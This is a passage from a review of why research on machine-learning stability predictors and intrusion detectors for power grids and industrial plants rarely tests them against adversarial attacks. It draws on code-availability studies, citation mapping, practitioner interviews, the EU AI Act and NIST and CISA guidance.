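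This explanation is plausible but untested. A researcher could test it by comparing the acceptance rates or citations of similar papers with and without attack tests. The existing figures also don't fit a simple competition for accuracy, since 157 of the 609 papers reported no numerical score. The same incentive affects papers about attacks, which look more impressive when the attack's success rate is close to 100%, as in *GAN-GRID*.

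### Missing code and unsuitable software

Efatinasab and colleagues describe practical obstacles. They found no openly available code for published stability predictors, so they had to build their own. Many well-known attacks had also not been tested or implemented for binary classification, in which a model chooses between two answers such as "stable" and "unstable". The attack library they used didn't support gradient attacks on decision trees.

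Sánchez and colleagues found that research on attacks rarely came with code. Only 6 of the 34 papers they reviewed (about 18%) included source code, compared with 39% in an earlier study of machine-learning papers at leading security conferences. Four of the six included code for the attack itself. Some had missing files or depended on outdated software. Only one set worked as supplied, and it apparently came from an earlier paper by the same three researchers and a colleague.

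These figures are among the firmest for any of the explanations, but they don't explain why a team would leave out attacks on its own predictor. Without shared code, it is difficult to repeat someone else's attack or compare two predictors fairly, but a team that has just trained its own predictor already has the model.

Binary classification is also a fairly minor obstacle. If a network outputs a probability p that the grid is unstable, a researcher can add a second output, 1 − p, and use software written for models with several classes. Decision trees are a more serious obstacle, but trial-and-error search still works on them, as it did in *GAN-GRID*.

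Unsuitable software therefore better explains why attack tests are weak than why they are missing. A researcher who runs only the attack methods a library supports may overestimate the model's robustness.

### Separate communities

Power engineers and security researchers attend different conferences and may not read each other's work. Lamberts and colleagues found a similar division within industrial intrusion detection. They mapped which papers cited one another and found two groups with few citations between them. One group of 102 papers used public data on the physical process, and the other group of 81 used public recordings of network traffic. Only 19 papers used both. They found no citation links for 125 papers, partly because the records were incomplete.

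That map shows how people working on the same problem can lose touch, but it does not measure the distance between power engineers and specialists in adversarial machine learning, which this explanation requires. There is some indirect evidence that findings from adversarial machine learning reach power engineering late. The 2024 smart-grid survey still describes defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's probabilities, as a way to make a model less sensitive to small changes. Carlini and Wagner had shown by 2017 that it adds little robustness against a stronger attack.

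The field's rapid growth may make the problem worse. At least 1,109 people published ideas for industrial detectors between 2019 and 2021. Many were presumably new to the subject and may have copied their evaluation methods from earlier papers. This is also a guess, because Lamberts and colleagues did not ask researchers why they chose their methods.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) suggests that security researchers do not do much better than others, as they should if separation from security research were the main cause. Arp, Quiring and colleagues examined 30 papers from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences, on subjects such as malware, network intrusions and online scams. Two reviewers separately checked each paper for ten common flaws, then discussed it with a third.

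Every paper had at least three of the ten flaws. One flaw was an inappropriate threat model, which in this study means failing to consider attacks on the learned model itself. The reviewers found this flaw, at least in part, in more than half of the papers. Security research exists because of attackers, yet many of the researchers had not asked how an attacker might respond to their model. Arp and colleagues insist that testing against attackers "is not an add-on" in this field.

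The study covers only 30 papers, which were not a random sample, and none of the listed topics involves a physical system. But the result makes it hard to blame the omission mainly on engineers' ignorance of security. The detectors that Erba and Tippenhauer defeated also came from leading security conferences.

Arp and colleagues then surveyed 135 authors from the 30 papers, and 49 replied. Most agreed that their community lacked awareness of the flaws. They considered some flaws, such as poor performance measures, easy to avoid, but not an inappropriate threat model. Difficulty may therefore be one reason studies left attacks out. Running a basic attack takes minutes, but working out what a real attacker could reach and change takes much longer, and in a power grid or water plant it requires knowledge of the equipment as well as the model.

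### What practitioners told interviewers

Two studies interviewed people in industry about attacks on machine-learning models. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all from Microsoft, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), in sessions that averaged about 80 minutes.

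| | Kumar and colleagues | Mink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 28 organisations | 21 people |
| Knew about attacks on models | 5 organisations had working knowledge | Just over half |
| Had defences in place | 3 of the 25 organisations that answered | 1 person had implemented one |
| Worked on power grids or water plants | None listed | None listed |

All 28 organisations in the earlier study said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, who worried mainly about phishing and malware, called attacks on models "futuristic". Many analysts expected popular machine-learning software to be secure against manipulation already, and some organisations left security to their cloud provider.

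Adversarial examples were a minor concern even among attacks on models. When asked which attack would affect them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world. Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be because the organisations had no physical products such as cars or drones. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to what a utility would choose.

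In a study by Mink and colleagues, only one participant, who worked in defence, recalled attacks on models ever being part of an assigned task, and even that team had to raise the subject with its clients. Participants had taken security courses, but these covered topics such as passwords and phishing. None had learned about attacks on models from a compliance course, and clients did not ask for such knowledge.

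Responsibility for protecting models was also unclear. Several participants had no contact with their company's security team, and some thought the job was somebody else's. A manager at a bank felt "covered" because the security team would stop an attack first. Mink and colleagues disagreed because the bank's clients could send their own inputs to the models and see the outputs without breaking into the bank's systems.

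This is the most direct evidence for the idea that model builders leave security to the people who protect the network. Doing so is dangerous for a bank whose clients can query its models. It is more reasonable for a stability predictor that accepts no outside queries, because an intruder would first have to get past the network's defences, but it fails once the intruder is inside, as happened at the Polish heat plants.

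Some participants also said that short deadlines left no time for defences. Others thought their employers or clients would refuse any loss of accuracy, especially in finance, where a less accurate model loses money directly. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports that an earlier study of 72 practitioners similarly found that awareness was low because functionality took priority over security.

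Neither set of interviews shows how common these attitudes are. Mink and colleagues recruited freelancers through the website Upwork and say they did not aim to measure prevalence. Kumar and colleagues spoke mainly to organisations in the United States and Europe, nearly seven years ago. Neither study asked academics why they had left an attack out of a paper. The interviews are better evidence of why companies don't demand tests against attacks. Academic authors may face the same lack of demand, but that is an inference.

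### Whether laws and official guidance have changed the incentives

For most of the period since 2018, utilities and their suppliers had little legal reason to ask how a learned model would perform under attack. In North America, the mandatory cybersecurity standards for the bulk power system, known as CIP, deal mainly with matters such as access to equipment, network boundaries and incident response. A utility can comply with these standards without measuring any model's accuracy under attack.

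Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures against poisoned training data and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The provider must also state in the instructions for use the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity levels against which it tested the system.

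High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A learned controller that keeps a grid within safe limits would probably qualify. A stability predictor that only advises operators is a less clear case. The Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity from the safety components, so the duty may not cover many intrusion detectors.

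The Act also sets no minimum robust accuracy and doesn't specify how large an attack a model must withstand. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail. Because the Act exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, it doesn't require researchers conducting a domain study to test anything. It could still influence research indirectly, if suppliers that need evidence of robustness begin to prefer models published with that evidence.

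The original timetable applied these duties to infrastructure from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards were late. On either timetable, the duties came too late to influence the studies published between 2018 and 2025.

Official guidance has become more specific but remains voluntary. In March 2025, NIST published a taxonomy of attacks that replaced the previous year's edition. A utility could use the taxonomy's terms in a contract to specify which attacks a supplier must test against, but NIST does not require testing or set a pass mark.

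The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is aimed at operators of industrial systems. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider carefully whether and where to use it, establish governance and testing, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail. It also encourages operators to ask suppliers how their products use AI. This could create the demand that Mink and colleagues found missing, but only if operators follow the advice and ask specifically about altered inputs. If they ask only about testing in general, a supplier could answer with an accuracy score measured on unaltered inputs.

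*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a guide published in August 2026, still recommends Arp and colleagues' list of flaws, and suggests that reading the list before an experiment is more useful than tuning the model further. The guide is written for people in cybersecurity, so the engineers who build stability predictors may never see it.

Some studies published in 2026 included attacks, but others still left them out. Chung and Zhang attacked their own voltage controller, and An, Stankovic and Ma tested their defence against attackers who knew how it worked. Ali and colleagues, like Subramanian and Stonier, used the four-node grid data and judged their stability predictors by accuracy on unaltered cases.
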